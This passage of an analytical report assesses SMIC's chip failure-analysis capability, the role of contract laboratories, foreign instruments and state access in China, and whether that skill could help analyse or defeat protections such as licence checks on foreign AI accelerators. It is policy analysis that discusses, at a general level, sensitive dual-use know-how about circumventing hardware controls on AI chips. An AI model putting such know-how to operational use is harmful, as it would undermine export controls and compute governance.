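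SMIC even published on problems close to those of N+1 and N+2. In one of the 2022 papers, presented that June, SMIC simulated "pitch walking", the uneven gaps that ridges of the wrong width cause in self-aligned quadruple patterning. A month later, TechInsights reported finding N+1 in a bitcoin miner. Four other titles mention FinFETs. Another paper, from SMIC's quality and reliability department, describes a way of using voltage to screen out chips likely to fail early. None of the seventeen titles describes failure analysis in the sense of locating a defect and cutting through it. The 2020 volume has a SMIC paper called "SRAM and Single Device Isolation analysis in FinFET Technology", but "isolation" may well mean the insulation between transistors rather than isolating a fault.

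The failure-analysis conferences can't settle the matter. SMIC had no paper at IPFA in 2018, before either company was listed, so having none later would not be a change. The contents lists for IEEE (2019), the 2023 meeting and IEEE (2024) name authors but not their employers. The list in IEEE's *2025 Conference of Science and Technology of Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers CSTIC under its new name, also omits employers. It includes a paper on extracting transistor parameters with machine learning by Byunghak Lee, who was at SMIC in 2019 but may have changed jobs since.

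Even a complete count of papers would be a poor measure of skill. GlobalFoundries had more than twenty papers at IPFA in 2018 and TSMC had two, but that doesn't mean TSMC was worse at finding defects. GlobalFoundries has a large factory in Singapore, where the conference took place, and its engineers evidently had permission to publish. Companies publish to impress customers and recruits, and SMIC can't use papers to advertise a process it doesn't publicly acknowledge.

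Sanctions don't always stop a company from discussing this kind of work either. The US government sanctioned Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, in October 2018. At CSTIC in 2020, three of its engineers presented software for removing noise from electron-microscope images in "sub-nm scale failure analysis". SMIC's silence about failure analysis on 7 nm-class chips should hardly change an analyst's estimate of whether it does the work, because SMIC would probably be silent both if it did the work secretly and if somebody else did it.

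Other documents could reveal more about the years after 2020. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so applications from the development of N+2 should be public by now. A patent shows that a company thought of a method, but not that it uses the method every day. A job advertisement for someone with experience using a particular nanoprobing machine on FinFETs would be better evidence of daily work, and a purchase notice for the machine would be even better.

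### Contract laboratories and foreign companies in China

A chipmaker can pay a contract laboratory, by the hour or by the sample, to examine its chips. These laboratories can do very detailed work on chips they know little about. TechInsights could measure the transistors in the Kirin 9000s even though it didn't make the chip, so someone outside SMIC could have done the nanoprobing for N+2.

Huawei has worked with such a laboratory. The 2020 CSTIC volume has two papers written jointly by staff of Huawei and WinTech Nano-Technology Services, a contract laboratory in Singapore. One compares copper, palladium-coated copper and silver wires for connecting a chip to its package. The other tests how well moulding plastic sticks to the metal frame inside the package. Wang Bisheng, one of the Huawei authors, also published with WinTech staff at IPFA in 2019 and 2023. The 2023 paper traced moisture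 through a chip's protective coating using heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen that instruments can distinguish from the ordinary kind. If Wang was still at Huawei then, the two companies were still working together four years after Huawei's listing.

All of this concerns packages and coatings, where the features are thousands of times larger than a fin. It shows that Huawei was willing to use an outside laboratory, but not that it used one for the Kirin. WinTech's address also doesn't reliably show where it does its work, because its parent company, listed in Shanghai since 2025, is in Suzhou.

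Taiwanese contract laboratories also make it harder to establish who did an analysis and where. Integrated Service Technology (iST), one of the largest, presented a method of preparing electron-microscope slices at IPFA in 2018 with a co-author from Peking University. iST also used to own the Shanghai testing company 苏试宜特, whose advertised services include circuit edit. A Chinese testing group has since bought the company, but its name still includes 宜特, iST's Chinese name. MA-tek, another Taiwanese firm, has also run a laboratory in Shanghai. If a SMIC sample were analysed in a Taiwanese-owned laboratory in Shanghai, the work would have taken place in China, but the owner would answer to Taiwanese law and might refuse a request from the Chinese state or report it. The local staff would find it much harder to refuse, and they could keep their skills and perhaps their instruments if the owner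 sold the laboratory.

The same is true of foreign chip companies. NXP, a Dutch company, had six papers from its Chinese operations at IPFA in 2018, more than Huawei, HiSilicon and SMIC combined. A paper at the 2024 conference covered defects in the thin oxide layers of a 14 nm FinFET chip. One of its authors, Gaojie Wen, has the same name as an NXP engineer in the 2018 programme. If NXP's Chinese staff wrote the paper, some of the most advanced failure analysis presented at the conference from mainland China came from a company that the Chinese government doesn't control.

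Still, SMIC probably did most of the N+2 analysis itself. GlobalFoundries' Dresden laboratory analyses several thousand failures a year on easier processes. A foundry that sent out that many samples would lose days on each round of yield learning and would have to show an outsider where its most secret process fails. Contractors are more useful for overflow, rare techniques and second opinions.

### Foreign instruments and software

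Most of the equipment in SMIC's laboratories is probably foreign. The instrument makers that presented at IPFA in 2018 included Thermo Fisher (United States); Hitachi, JEOL and Hamamatsu (Japan); Zeiss and Kleindiek (Germany); and Tescan (Czech Republic). Together, their instruments cover every step from photon emission to the final slice. No Chinese instrument maker was on the programme.

These companies do more than deliver machines. Two Thermo Fisher employees in Shanghai co-wrote a paper for CSTIC 2020 on raising the yield of power chips, together with two people from SiEn, a factory in Qingdao. One of the two from SiEn was Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC. Power chips have coarser features than advanced chips, but the paper shows that an instrument maker's staff can take part in a Chinese factory's yield work. Some of the skill behind a Chinese factory's yield may therefore belong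 to people who would have to leave if their government told them to.

HiSilicon's scan diagnosis had a similar dependence. ASM International's *Mr. Wu yang* (2017) lists a co-author of the HiSilicon paper at a leading supplier of the diagnosis software, Mentor Graphics in Oregon. Germany's Siemens now owns Mentor, but American export rules still apply to software developed in the US. Some contact continued, and in June 2022, eighteen months after SMIC's listing, a SMIC engineer and a Mentor employee in Oregon presented a joint paper on optimising masks for "advanced nodes".

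Since September 2024, the US has required licences to export certain scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, and software that reconstructs a chip's layout from the images. SMIC and Huawei also need licences for other American instruments because they are on the Entity List. An October 2022 rule restricts Americans from supporting China's advanced chip factories, including by servicing their machines.

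Suppose that every foreign supplier stopped all sales, repairs and updates tomorrow. The effects would differ a lot between resources:

| Resource | In the first months | After several years |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' experience | Unaffected | Keeps growing if they have instruments to use |
| Electrical testers | Keep working | Chinese suppliers could replace many of them |
| Optical localization instruments | Keep working | Gradual loss of cameras, lasers and lenses |
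| Ion-beam machines and electron microscopes | Keep working until parts wear out | The most serious loss |
| Scan diagnosis software | Works until the licences expire | HiSilicon would need a replacement |

The entries are judgements, but evidence supports some of them. At CSTIC in 2022, engineers from Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, reported on using a tester from the Chinese firm Semitronix to measure test structures on wafers. Replacing an ion-beam machine is harder than replacing a tester. Its gallium source typically lasts one or two thousand hours, or six to twelve weeks of continuous work, and the operator then needs a new one. Chinese firms could learn to make these sources, and some already sell electron microscopes, but matching the precision of the best foreign machines would take longer.

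Diagnosis software is probably easier to replace than its price suggests. The basic algorithms are in published papers, and HiSilicon could use its own test-compression format for future chips instead of relying on a vendor's secret one. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design software for 14 nm chips and older generations. That makes it more likely that they have a good diagnosis tool for N+2, but doesn't prove it.

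Export controls that cut off China's supply of instruments would hurt SMIC's yields more than they would hinder a small project to analyse foreign chips. Yield work needs many machines running every day for years. A team examining a few dozen smuggled accelerators might need one machine of each kind for some months, and could keep it running with parts from another machine.

### What the state could call on

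China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and state-backed investors hold large stakes in SMIC. If the state asked SMIC to lend it, say, three engineers for six months, the company would find it hard to refuse, and the arrangement would be easy to hide.

SMIC does ordinary research with state institutions. At CSTIC in 2019, SMIC staff in Beijing co-wrote a paper with the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the academy's university. A SMIC subsidiary, also in Beijing, co-wrote another with the same two institutions. In 2022 a SMIC engineer listed Peking University as a second affiliation. Such links are normal in any country with a chip industry, and nothing suggests that the papers concerned security. But they do mean that people at SMIC and these institutions have worked together.

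State bodies also have failure-analysis laboratories. At IPFA in 2018, CEPREI, a reliability-testing institute under China's industry ministry, presented work on power devices and on contamination around bonding wires. The military's National University of Defense Technology presented a study of solder joints that fail intermittently. The most relevant paper came from the China Academy of Space Technology. Its title, "Failure Analysis and Improvement of Bandgap Start-up Circuit by FIB", suggests that the academy's engineers used a focused ion beam to edit the circuit. Bandgap circuits supply a reference voltage and tend to have large features, so the edit was probably far easier than one on an N+2 chip.

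Later programmes contain hints of finer work. A 2019 paper covers transmission electron microscopy of devices below 10 nm. Three of its five authors have surnames and initials that match those of researchers at the Institute of Microelectronics, but all three names are common. Two names from CEPREI's 2018 papers also appear on a 2024 paper about locating chip faults by heating the wiring with a laser.

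None of these programmes shows SMIC or HiSilicon engineers examining a foreign chip for the state, but a security laboratory would not present such a project at a public conference in Singapore. We can therefore infer even less from the absence of evidence here than we can for SMIC's yield work.

Singapore gives some idea of what a state can do without a leading-edge chipmaker. At IPFA in 2018, researchers from Temasek Laboratories, a defence research centre at Nanyang Technological University, used a laser probe to find which physical cells in a chip's memory held which bits. In 2023 several of them presented a security evaluation of smart watch microcontrollers at the same conference. They used failure-analysis instruments and published the results, and none of the authors listed a chipmaker as an employer.

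A Chinese security laboratory could do the same. The instruments cost a few million dollars each, which a state can easily afford, and it is easier to evade licence requirements for a handful of machines than for a factory's worth. Experienced engineers are harder to get. An engineer who has prepared hundreds of slices from N+2 chips knows how far to thin the silicon before it cracks and how to stop at the right layer of metal. SMIC and HiSilicon are the most likely places in China to find such people, with Hua Hong and the contract laboratories as alternatives. So the state could probably call on the people who did the analysis, but it might need only a few of them and would not have to use SMIC's laboratory.

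## Testing other explanations for SMIC's progress

SMIC and HiSilicon had people who knew how to find a defect and cut through it. But the argument that they must have done this on 7 nm-class chips assumes that SMIC had to solve its own problems, and it may have had a lot of help. SMIC would have had fewer faults to find if it copied a working process or hired people who had already debugged one. It could also have left more faults unfixed if it had generous backers and a customer who couldn't buy elsewhere. Several of these explanations are probably partly true, so the important question is how much laboratory work each would have saved SMIC.

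### Copying TSMC's process

The claim that SMIC copied TSMC goes back to a TechInsights product brief on the MinerVa miner, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* in July 2022. The brief said that initial images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". After a fuller comparison, TechInsights reported only "many similarities" in *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. That is a much weaker claim, since any two 7 nm-class processes that use fins and no EUV will have a lot in common.

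SMIC's history makes the stronger version easy to believe. TSMC first sued it for stealing trade secrets in December 2003, and SMIC agreed to pay $175 million, according to The Recorder's *Chip Makers Settle Trade Secrets Suit* (2005). The settlement let each company use the other's patents but gave SMIC no licence to use TSMC's trade secrets, according to the announcement carried by Design & Reuse. TSMC sued again in 2006, alleging that SMIC had copied its documents down to the typographical errors. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* records that in 2009 a California jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims. TSMC (2009) announced that SMIC then agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid under the first settlement.

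The trade secrets in TSMC's case against SMIC concerned 130 nm processes and the next few generations. TSMC didn't sell chips with fins until years later, so SMIC could not have learned how to etch fins from those secrets. The verdict is good evidence that SMIC was willing to copy in the 2000s, but weak evidence about what it did in 2020.

The case also suggests that copying saves only part of the work. SMIC had taken TSMC's secrets for processes of roughly the 65 nm era, but it still needed a laboratory to find out why its transistors failed. In 2009, the year of the verdict, SMIC's engineers published the paper in which they nanoprobed faulty memory cells from the 65 nm generation.

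*Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) makes the best technical case against simple copying. SMIC's N+1 process had fins further apart than TSMC's 10 nm process, and the same gate and second-layer wire pitches. SMIC made up the lost density by using cells only six wiring tracks high and separating neighbouring cells with a single diffusion break, which takes up one gate's width instead of two. TSMC's first 7 nm process did not have the single diffusion break, which TSMC introduced on N7+. Jones calculates a density of 89 million transistors per mm² for N+1, which means SMIC reached a density very similar to that of TSMC's first 7 nm process by a different route.

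Later chips fit this account. A complete copy of TSMC's process would have included its 57 nm gate pitch, but SMIC's gate pitch was still 63 nm on N+2 and reached 57 nm only on N+3, in 2025. Ahmad and Wagner also note that N+2's memory cells were larger than those on comparable processes. Jones suspected that SMIC had spaced its gates widely on N+1 because it was struggling to fit contacts with low enough electrical resistance and thin insulating spacers between them. If so, SMIC knew what dimensions to aim for but could not yet make transistors that worked well at them.

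SMIC probably did borrow from TSMC. Knowing the order of the manufacturing steps, the materials and the target dimensions saves a company from trying many things that don't work. According to TechInsights' count, reported by Clarke, SMIC took two years to get from 14 nm to 7 nm, while TSMC took three years to get there from 16 nm. That speed suggests outside knowledge, though a follower also benefits from knowing that the goal is reachable.

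A company can also get such knowledge without stolen documents, by buying a phone with a TSMC-made processor, cutting the processor into thin slices and measuring them, as TechInsights does. If SMIC copied TSMC this way, it needed much the same skill in cross-sectioning and electron microscopy that copying supposedly made unnecessary.

### Hiring people who had done it before

Liang Mong Song led research at TSMC, later worked for Samsung, and became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. He has stayed out of public view in recent years, but *梁孟松低調神隱4年？*, an October 2026 article by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, reports that he remains in SMIC's top management and received more than 80,000 restricted share units in April. The article credits him with leading the development of SMIC's advanced processes. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC has many other engineers from Taiwan who used to work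 for TSMC.

Experience of this kind can save laboratory time. Suppose chains of vias start failing near the edge of the wafer. An engineer who has never seen this may have to cut open twenty of them to find the pattern. Someone who spent a year on the same problem at TSMC may guess that the metal lining is too thin there, and need only two cuts to confirm it. Over hundreds of faults, this would save a lot of time. But somebody still has to make those cuts, and the guess will sometimes be wrong because SMIC's process differs from TSMC's.

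In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, but which he did not act on, Liang shared the credit with his team. He wrote that more than 2,000 engineers had worked under him to take SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm. Some of them must have learned how to diagnose the faults he recognised. Where an engineer learned this skill, whether in Hsinchu or Shanghai, matters little to an analyst assessing whether China has it, as long as that engineer now works in Shanghai and trains others. Hiring therefore explains how China acquired the skill more than it challenges the argument that China has it.

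Advice from people who remain abroad is a more serious alternative explanation. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023) cites industry sources who said that SMIC had received significant foreign technical advice before and after the American restrictions of October 2022, although only from non-Americans after that date. It also reports that South Korean firms were training Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run factories. A consultant in Seoul could identify a fault from a microscope image, and the expertise would stay in Korea. But SMIC would still have had to find the right spot on the chip and make the image, and the training would have left some skill in China.

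In the most relevant recent recruitment case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) reports the allegation that between 2023 and 2024 the manager conspired with a Hong Kong national, who has since died, to set up a materials analysis company in China called CSMAC. In the chip industry, materials analysis usually includes cross-sectioning and electron microscopy. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026).

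Press accounts differ on how many people prosecutors charged. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports four, while Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026) mentions only one. TSMC says it recovered every copied document, but people may still remember some of what the documents contained.

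The case does not explain SMIC's progress up to the Kirin 9000s, because the alleged plan dates from 2023 at the earliest, when N+2 was already in production or close to it. It also doesn't link the company to SMIC. If the allegations are true, the case suggests that somebody thought China had too few laboratories of this kind, or at least that another one would find customers. That is a slight reason not to assume that the skill was plentiful there.

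Recruitment in general is common. BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026) reports that Taiwanese investigators announced in August 2026 that they had searched 64 locations and interviewed 114 people about 17 Chinese-funded companies suspected of poaching engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports 166 investigations and at least 36 convictions since 2020. These cases include companies accused of hiding their Chinese backers and running unauthorised offices in Taiwan, where engineers can work for a Chinese company without moving to China. This arrangement suits chip design much better than failure analysis, because design needs little more than a computer, while failure analysis needs wafers and many microscopes.

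### What Huawei learned at TSMC

In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, according to CSIS, and TSMC made the processors for both. Ahmad and Wagner recount that Huawei was then the only customer for N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, and one of the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm process.

An early customer learns more than a later one because a foundry discovers many of its faults on the first large product it makes, and the product's designer has to help. The designer's engineers run scan diagnosis on the failing dies, learn which arrangements of wires cause failures, and see how quickly a healthy process improves. By 2017, HiSilicon was already mining diagnosis data to raise yield in production. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to help SMIC reach a high yield, as Apple does for TSMC.

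Two features of SMIC's chips might look like signs of Huawei's influence. SMIC has used the single diffusion break since N+1, and on N+2 and N+3 it fits three wires of a lower metal layer into the width of two gates. TSMC's first 7 nm process had neither feature, but N7+, which only Huawei used, had both.

This is intriguing but not strong evidence. Intel's 10 nm process also had both features, and Intel described it at a conference in 2017. The miner chip with the single diffusion break was in production by July 2021, less than a year after Huawei lost access to TSMC. SMIC had therefore probably chosen that feature before Huawei needed SMIC as a main supplier.

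Customers also have limited information to pass on. TSMC gives them layout rules, electrical models and test results for their own chips, but not the gas flows, temperatures and etching times. N7+ also used EUV for some layers, so its recipe would have been of limited use to SMIC.

Huawei could have told SMIC which layouts to avoid and which failing dies to cut open first, but not what was wrong inside them. Its help would have reduced the number of dies to examine, though SMIC or a contract laboratory would still have had to do nearly all the physical work. Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, is also Chinese, so this explanation would mean that more of the skill is in China.

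### State money and a captive market

The remaining explanation is that SMIC never had to find most of its defects because it could afford the losses they caused. In June 2026 the Big Fund, China's national investment fund for the chip industry, became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). Ma reports that Chinese customers provided 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei, the most important customer for SMIC's advanced processes, cannot take its orders back to TSMC.

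When the miner chip came to light, a consultant interviewed in the South China Morning Post's *China's top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say* thought that 7 nm was the limit for older lithography and that yields at 7 nm might not be great. A phone processor wouldn't need great yields. CSIS assumes a price of $10,000 a wafer and 550 Kirin 9000s dies on each, or $18 a die. At a yield of 50%, a working die costs $36, and at 10% it costs $182. SMIC's real costs may be higher, but a phone that sells for nearly $1,000 can include an expensive processor. CSIS also calculates that 35,000 such wafers a month would cost $4.2 billion a year, and it puts China's total state support for the industry at more than $100 billion.

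Money could therefore have kept a very poor process running, but it could not so easily have provided more wafers. Huawei expected to sell about 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC-made processors. Even if SMIC had devoted 35,000 wafers a month to those processors, it would have needed a yield of 26%. One of CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7 nm production in 2023 at only a third of that, which would have required a yield of 78%. Huawei's forecast may have been too optimistic, and SMIC was adding capacity, but wafers were still scarce. A factory that can't buy all the machines it wants can still double its output of working chips by doubling its yield. Sanctions therefore gave SMIC more reason to look for defects, even as subsidies made the losses from them easier to bear.

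The growing size of SMIC's dies also counts against this explanation. The MinerVa chip measures only 19.3 mm². A process with two fatal defects per cm² would yield 68% on a die that small, but only 12% on the Kirin 9000s and about one working die in 3,000 on the 400 mm² Ascend 950. SMIC could have sold mining chips made on such a poor process. But if it also makes the 950, as seems likely, no plausible subsidy can explain how it moved from mining chips to the 950 without reducing defects.

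A subsidy also cannot make up for a systematic defect that ruins every die, because there are then no working chips to sell. SMIC had to find and remove every such defect before it could sell any phone processors, and it would have had to cut through some of the faulty dies to see what was wrong.

If SMIC simply accepted low yields, it would have needed less failure analysis than under any of the other explanations. A factory that accepted a 10% yield might need hundreds of careful cross-sections during development, then very few afterwards. But CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's yield at roughly 50%, and Patel and colleagues rejected some commentators' claim that it was as low as 10% in 2023.

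### What had to be debugged in China

A recipe for etching a layer specifies the gases, pressure, power and time. The same settings on another machine remove material at a slightly different rate, because the chamber walls have aged differently or a valve opens a little more slowly. If a factory needs a film 16 nm thick and its machine deposits 5% too much, the film is 0.8 nm too thick. Quadruple patterning uses two such films, one after the other, so errors of that size add up quickly when neighbouring wires are about 10 nm apart.

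Patel and colleagues point out that SMIC's ASML lithography machines belong to the same series that TSMC used to ramp up its first 7 nm process, so lithography settings would have carried over better than they do for most copyists. But they count more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical, and each layer also needs etching, cleaning and deposition. Even Intel, which owns all its recipes, made a policy of duplicating equipment and settings exactly from one factory to the next, because small differences reduced its yield. Particles are even harder to plan for, because they come from SMIC's own pumps, pipes and chambers, and no document from Taiwan could show where they would land.

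CSIS similarly argues that in 2021 SMIC already had machines that could make more complicated 7 nm chips, but was held back by a lack of experience and skill in using them. If so, SMIC improved between the miner and the Kirin 9000s largely by learning on the factory floor, which would have included a good deal of failure analysis.

N+3 gives better evidence of independent work than the earlier processes, because it differs from TSMC's N6 in ways that created new faults to find. One difference, its ratio of three wires to two gates, is weak evidence by itself because N+2 had the same ratio and TSMC has used it elsewhere. The lowest metal layer is stronger evidence, because its finer pitch requires quadruple patterning, which N6 does not need for that layer. N+3 also fits five of that layer's wires between a cell's power rails, while N+2 and N6 fit four.

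TSMC could not have supplied a proven recipe for that layer, because it switched to EUV for wires this fine. The closest precedent is Intel's 10 nm process, which also used quadruple patterning for wires, at a slightly looser pitch. Intel planned to sell chips made with this process in 2016, but it struggled with yields and didn't ship them in volume until 2019. Intel had these difficulties despite its experienced staff and unrestricted access to equipment, so there is little reason to think that SMIC could have done something similar by following instructions.

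Ahmad and Wagner's images show one of the places where SMIC must have experimented. The trenches for the lowest wires on N+3 narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above, and lining material has collected there. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps copper fill a trench without leaving a void. To find out whether a given shape fills properly, engineers have to cut through some trenches and inspect them.

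SMIC still trails the leading chipmakers, and the gap has grown from four years in 2023 to six in 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. A company with a steady supply of TSMC's secrets might be expected to keep pace, but SMIC's lack of EUV machines could explain the widening gap on its own.

### Weighing the explanations with odds

An analyst can combine these judgements by estimating the odds that China had laboratories, whoever owned them, that could locate and cut through defects in 7 nm-class chips when SMIC needed this done. The evidence is SMIC's production record: phone processors in volume, larger dies and reports of rising yields. The numbers below are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

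1. Set the record aside and judge how likely such laboratories are on other grounds, such as SMIC's older papers and the instruments it could buy. Say the answer is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.
2. Estimate how likely the record would be with such laboratories and without them. If the two figures are 50% and 10%, the record is five times as likely with them.
3. Multiply the odds by that ratio. Here 4 to 1 becomes 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

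Someone who finds the rival explanations persuasive will think SMIC could have managed quite well without capable laboratories in China. Raising the probability of that from 10% to 25% cuts the likelihood ratio to 2. The odds that China has such laboratories are then 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

| Probability before considering the record | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 83% |
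| 80% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |

The starting figure matters at least as much as the ratio. If the analyst arrived at 80% partly by thinking about the Kirin 9000s, then multiplying the odds by 5 counts the same evidence twice. Repeated news stories can cause a similar error. If the analyst treats three reports of a rising yield as separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 5, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 500 to 1. But if all three reports came from the same person at Huawei, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds should be 20 to 1.

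The rival explanations also can't lower the probability below its starting value of 80%. Even if copying, hiring and subsidy fully explained the record, making it equally likely with or without the laboratories, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would not change. Only evidence that is more likely if the laboratories did not exist would lower it, such as shipping records showing that SMIC regularly sent failed 7 nm-class dies abroad for analysis.

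A likelihood ratio of 5 is easier to defend than a ratio of 2. Engineers hired from TSMC and diagnosis experts at HiSilicon would be part of China's capability, so their contribution doesn't make SMIC's record more likely in the absence of that capability. Only two of the explanations make it more likely: foreigners did the analysis elsewhere, or there was a willingness to live with defects that nobody had identified. Both probably played some part at SMIC, but the first would have been slow, and the second fits badly with the move to larger dies.

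## Judging whether the skill carries over to a foreign AI chip

A laboratory that can find a badly filled contact in a Kirin processor can also open an Nvidia H100 and look inside. How much that would help depends on what the laboratory wants from the chip. It could have any of four aims, each usually harder than the one before:

1. Describe the chip's structure, meaning its dimensions, materials, layers and main blocks.
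2. Understand how a protected function works, such as the circuit that checks a licence.
3. Defeat the protection on one chip, which has to keep working afterwards.
4. Defeat it on thousands of chips, enough for a large AI cluster.

Yield work is most like describing a chip. Engineers who investigate a failed die measure its wires, fins and contacts and identify the materials in them. They don't have to work out what the circuit is for, because its designers can tell them, and nobody expects the die to work again. The skill could therefore carry over to describing a foreign chip but not to harder tasks.

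### What outsiders have learned about SMIC's chips

Western laboratories have already shown that they can describe a chip without its maker's help. SMIC declined to comment when TechInsights found its 7 nm-class process in a bitcoin miner, according to the South China Morning Post, so TechInsights had to rely on the chip itself. A year later, TechInsights analysed the Kirin 9000s much more fully. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* maps the large blocks on the die. In its study of the chip's transistors, TechInsights also counted 13 metal layers, 12 of copper and one of aluminium.

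Ahmad and Wagner even drew conclusions about how SMIC and Huawei work. In the Kirin 9030 they found only one set of standard cells, whereas TSMC's N6 offers a compact set and a faster one. They suggest that SMIC has fewer customers and that Chinese chip designers have more limited software. They also worked out how SMIC prints its fins. The fins in the processor cores fitted more than one explanation, so they settled the question by finding a single printing pattern that would produce both those fins and the ones in a nearby memory block.

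The same teardown shows the limits of describing what is visible on a chip. Ahmad and Wagner could see that the phone's smallest processor cores had shrunk, but not whether Huawei had changed their design. They inferred that it had because the cores did more per clock cycle than before in speed tests on working phones. The tests did not show what Huawei had changed. An analyst studying a licence check has the same problem, because a good photograph of a circuit does not show how it works.

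Neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis has run a chip factory. SemiAnalysis spent 18 months building its laboratory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, and has already earned money from examining data-centre chips. According to TechInsights' *Investments*, the company has verified TSMC's 3 nm process, using the processor from an iPhone 15 Pro, and is preparing for 2 nm. This is good evidence that Chinese laboratories could describe an American AI chip. It also makes SMIC's yields less relevant, because a country evidently doesn't need a successful foundry to do this work.

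### How the two jobs differ

| | A failed Huawei die | A foreign AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design data | HiSilicon has it | Missing |
| Test access | Full, with the right answers known | Whatever the finished product allows |
| Process | SMIC's N+2 or N+3 | TSMC's 5 nm or 3 nm class |
| Packaging | Engineers can examine the die before packaging | Large dies mounted beside stacks of memory |
| Samples | Thousands, at no extra cost | Dozens or hundreds, bought or smuggled |
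| Destroying the sample | No loss | Acceptable for study, but not if the chip must work afterwards |
| Resistance to analysis | None | Possibly a great deal |

The main difference in analysing a foreign chip is the lack of design data and test access. Scan diagnosis, for instance, needs a wrong bit to trace and the designer's files, and an analyst studying a working foreign chip has neither. Makers of secure chips also usually close off the test connections before sale. Optical localization and electron microscopy carry over better because the instruments work on any maker's chips, though it is harder to tell which circuit an image shows without a layout.

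Software at GlobalFoundries in Dresden could not reliably identify a broken wire, even with a complete layout for comparison. An analyst of a foreign chip has no layout and can compare images of the chip only with images of another copy.

The difference in process is smaller than the node names suggest. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips on customised 5 nm-class processes and the newer Rubin chips on a 3 nm-class one. On TSMC's original 5 nm process, gates repeat about every 51 nm and the tightest wires about every 30 nm, compared with 57 nm and 32.5 nm on SMIC's N+3. Engineers who regularly cut through N+3 chips are therefore used to features nearly as small as those on TSMC's 5 nm process, while those who have worked only on N+2 would find the change harder. Instruments exist for the 3 nm class too. The programme in IEEE (2024) includes a paper by Rummel, Kemmler and colleagues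 on finding and examining leaky gates in a 3 nm device inside an electron microscope.

A foreign chip with familiar dimensions may still contain unfamiliar materials. Douglass and Godin, who work for an equipment maker, describe in EDFA Magazine a machine that strips a whole chip layer by layer with a broad beam of ions. Operators have to adjust the beam until metal and insulator wear away at the same rate, and readjust it for chips from a different factory or with a different architecture. Settings for an SMIC chip would therefore not work unchanged on a TSMC chip, but a Chinese laboratory could practise on TSMC-made phone processors before working on a scarce accelerator.

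Future chips will differ more from those SMIC's engineers know. Backside power delivery puts the power wiring behind the transistors, where it blocks the view that laboratories now use to locate faults in a running chip. TSMC is introducing it with its A16 process, which also uses gates that surround the channel instead of fins, and SMIC's N+3 has neither feature. The title of an Intel paper at ISTFA (2025) calls these two changes "paradigm shifts" for fault isolation. Backside power should hinder measurements on live chips much more than destructive imaging, where it would mainly add layers to remove.

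Packaging is also unfamiliar, though probably not a serious barrier. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030's package was organic throughout, with memory above the processor and no silicon base. In an H100, the processor sits beside stacks of memory on a thin slab of silicon that connects them. But Huawei's Ascend 910C also combines large dies with stacked memory, so Chinese engineers have handled this kind of product. SemiAnalysis, an outsider, has taken apart a stacked optical component built with TSMC's packaging. Packaging matters more when the chip has to keep working, because an H100 can draw about 700 watts and anyone measuring it while it runs has to cool it with part of its package missing.

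### The supply of samples

At a yield of 40%, a wafer with 78 Ascend dies leaves SMIC with about 47 failed dies, any of which its engineers can destroy during analysis. A foreign accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the analyst may have to get it from a smuggler. This would be a serious obstacle for a university, but a government could buy fifty chips for $1.5 million, assuming $30,000 each, which is less than the price of some of the microscopes.

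Fifty chips might be plenty for finding out how a mechanism works. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, reports that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because mistakes in preparing a sample are irreversible. That is still a small number of chips. Broken accelerators would also work for studying the chip's structure, and they should be cheaper.

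Export controls would have to be almost perfect to keep fifty chips out of China. They can do more to limit the number of chips worth unlocking. If only a few hundred governed accelerators reach China, an attacker gains very little from a method that could unlock thousands.

If someone wants to use a chip after defeating its protection, the chip has to survive the work. Skill in stripping, slicing and thinning chips until nothing is left is therefore less valuable for this purpose than its precision might suggest.

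### Chinese reverse-engineering companies

Chinese companies already sell analysis of other companies' chips. One of the best documented is Cellix (芯愿景), a Beijing firm founded in 2002. In *项目实施报告* (2021), its report to Zhengzhou University on a finished contract, the company says it has analysed more than 40,000 types of chip, at nodes as advanced as 5 nm. An earlier article by the Hong Kong financial site Finet said the most advanced node Cellix had analysed was 7 nm.

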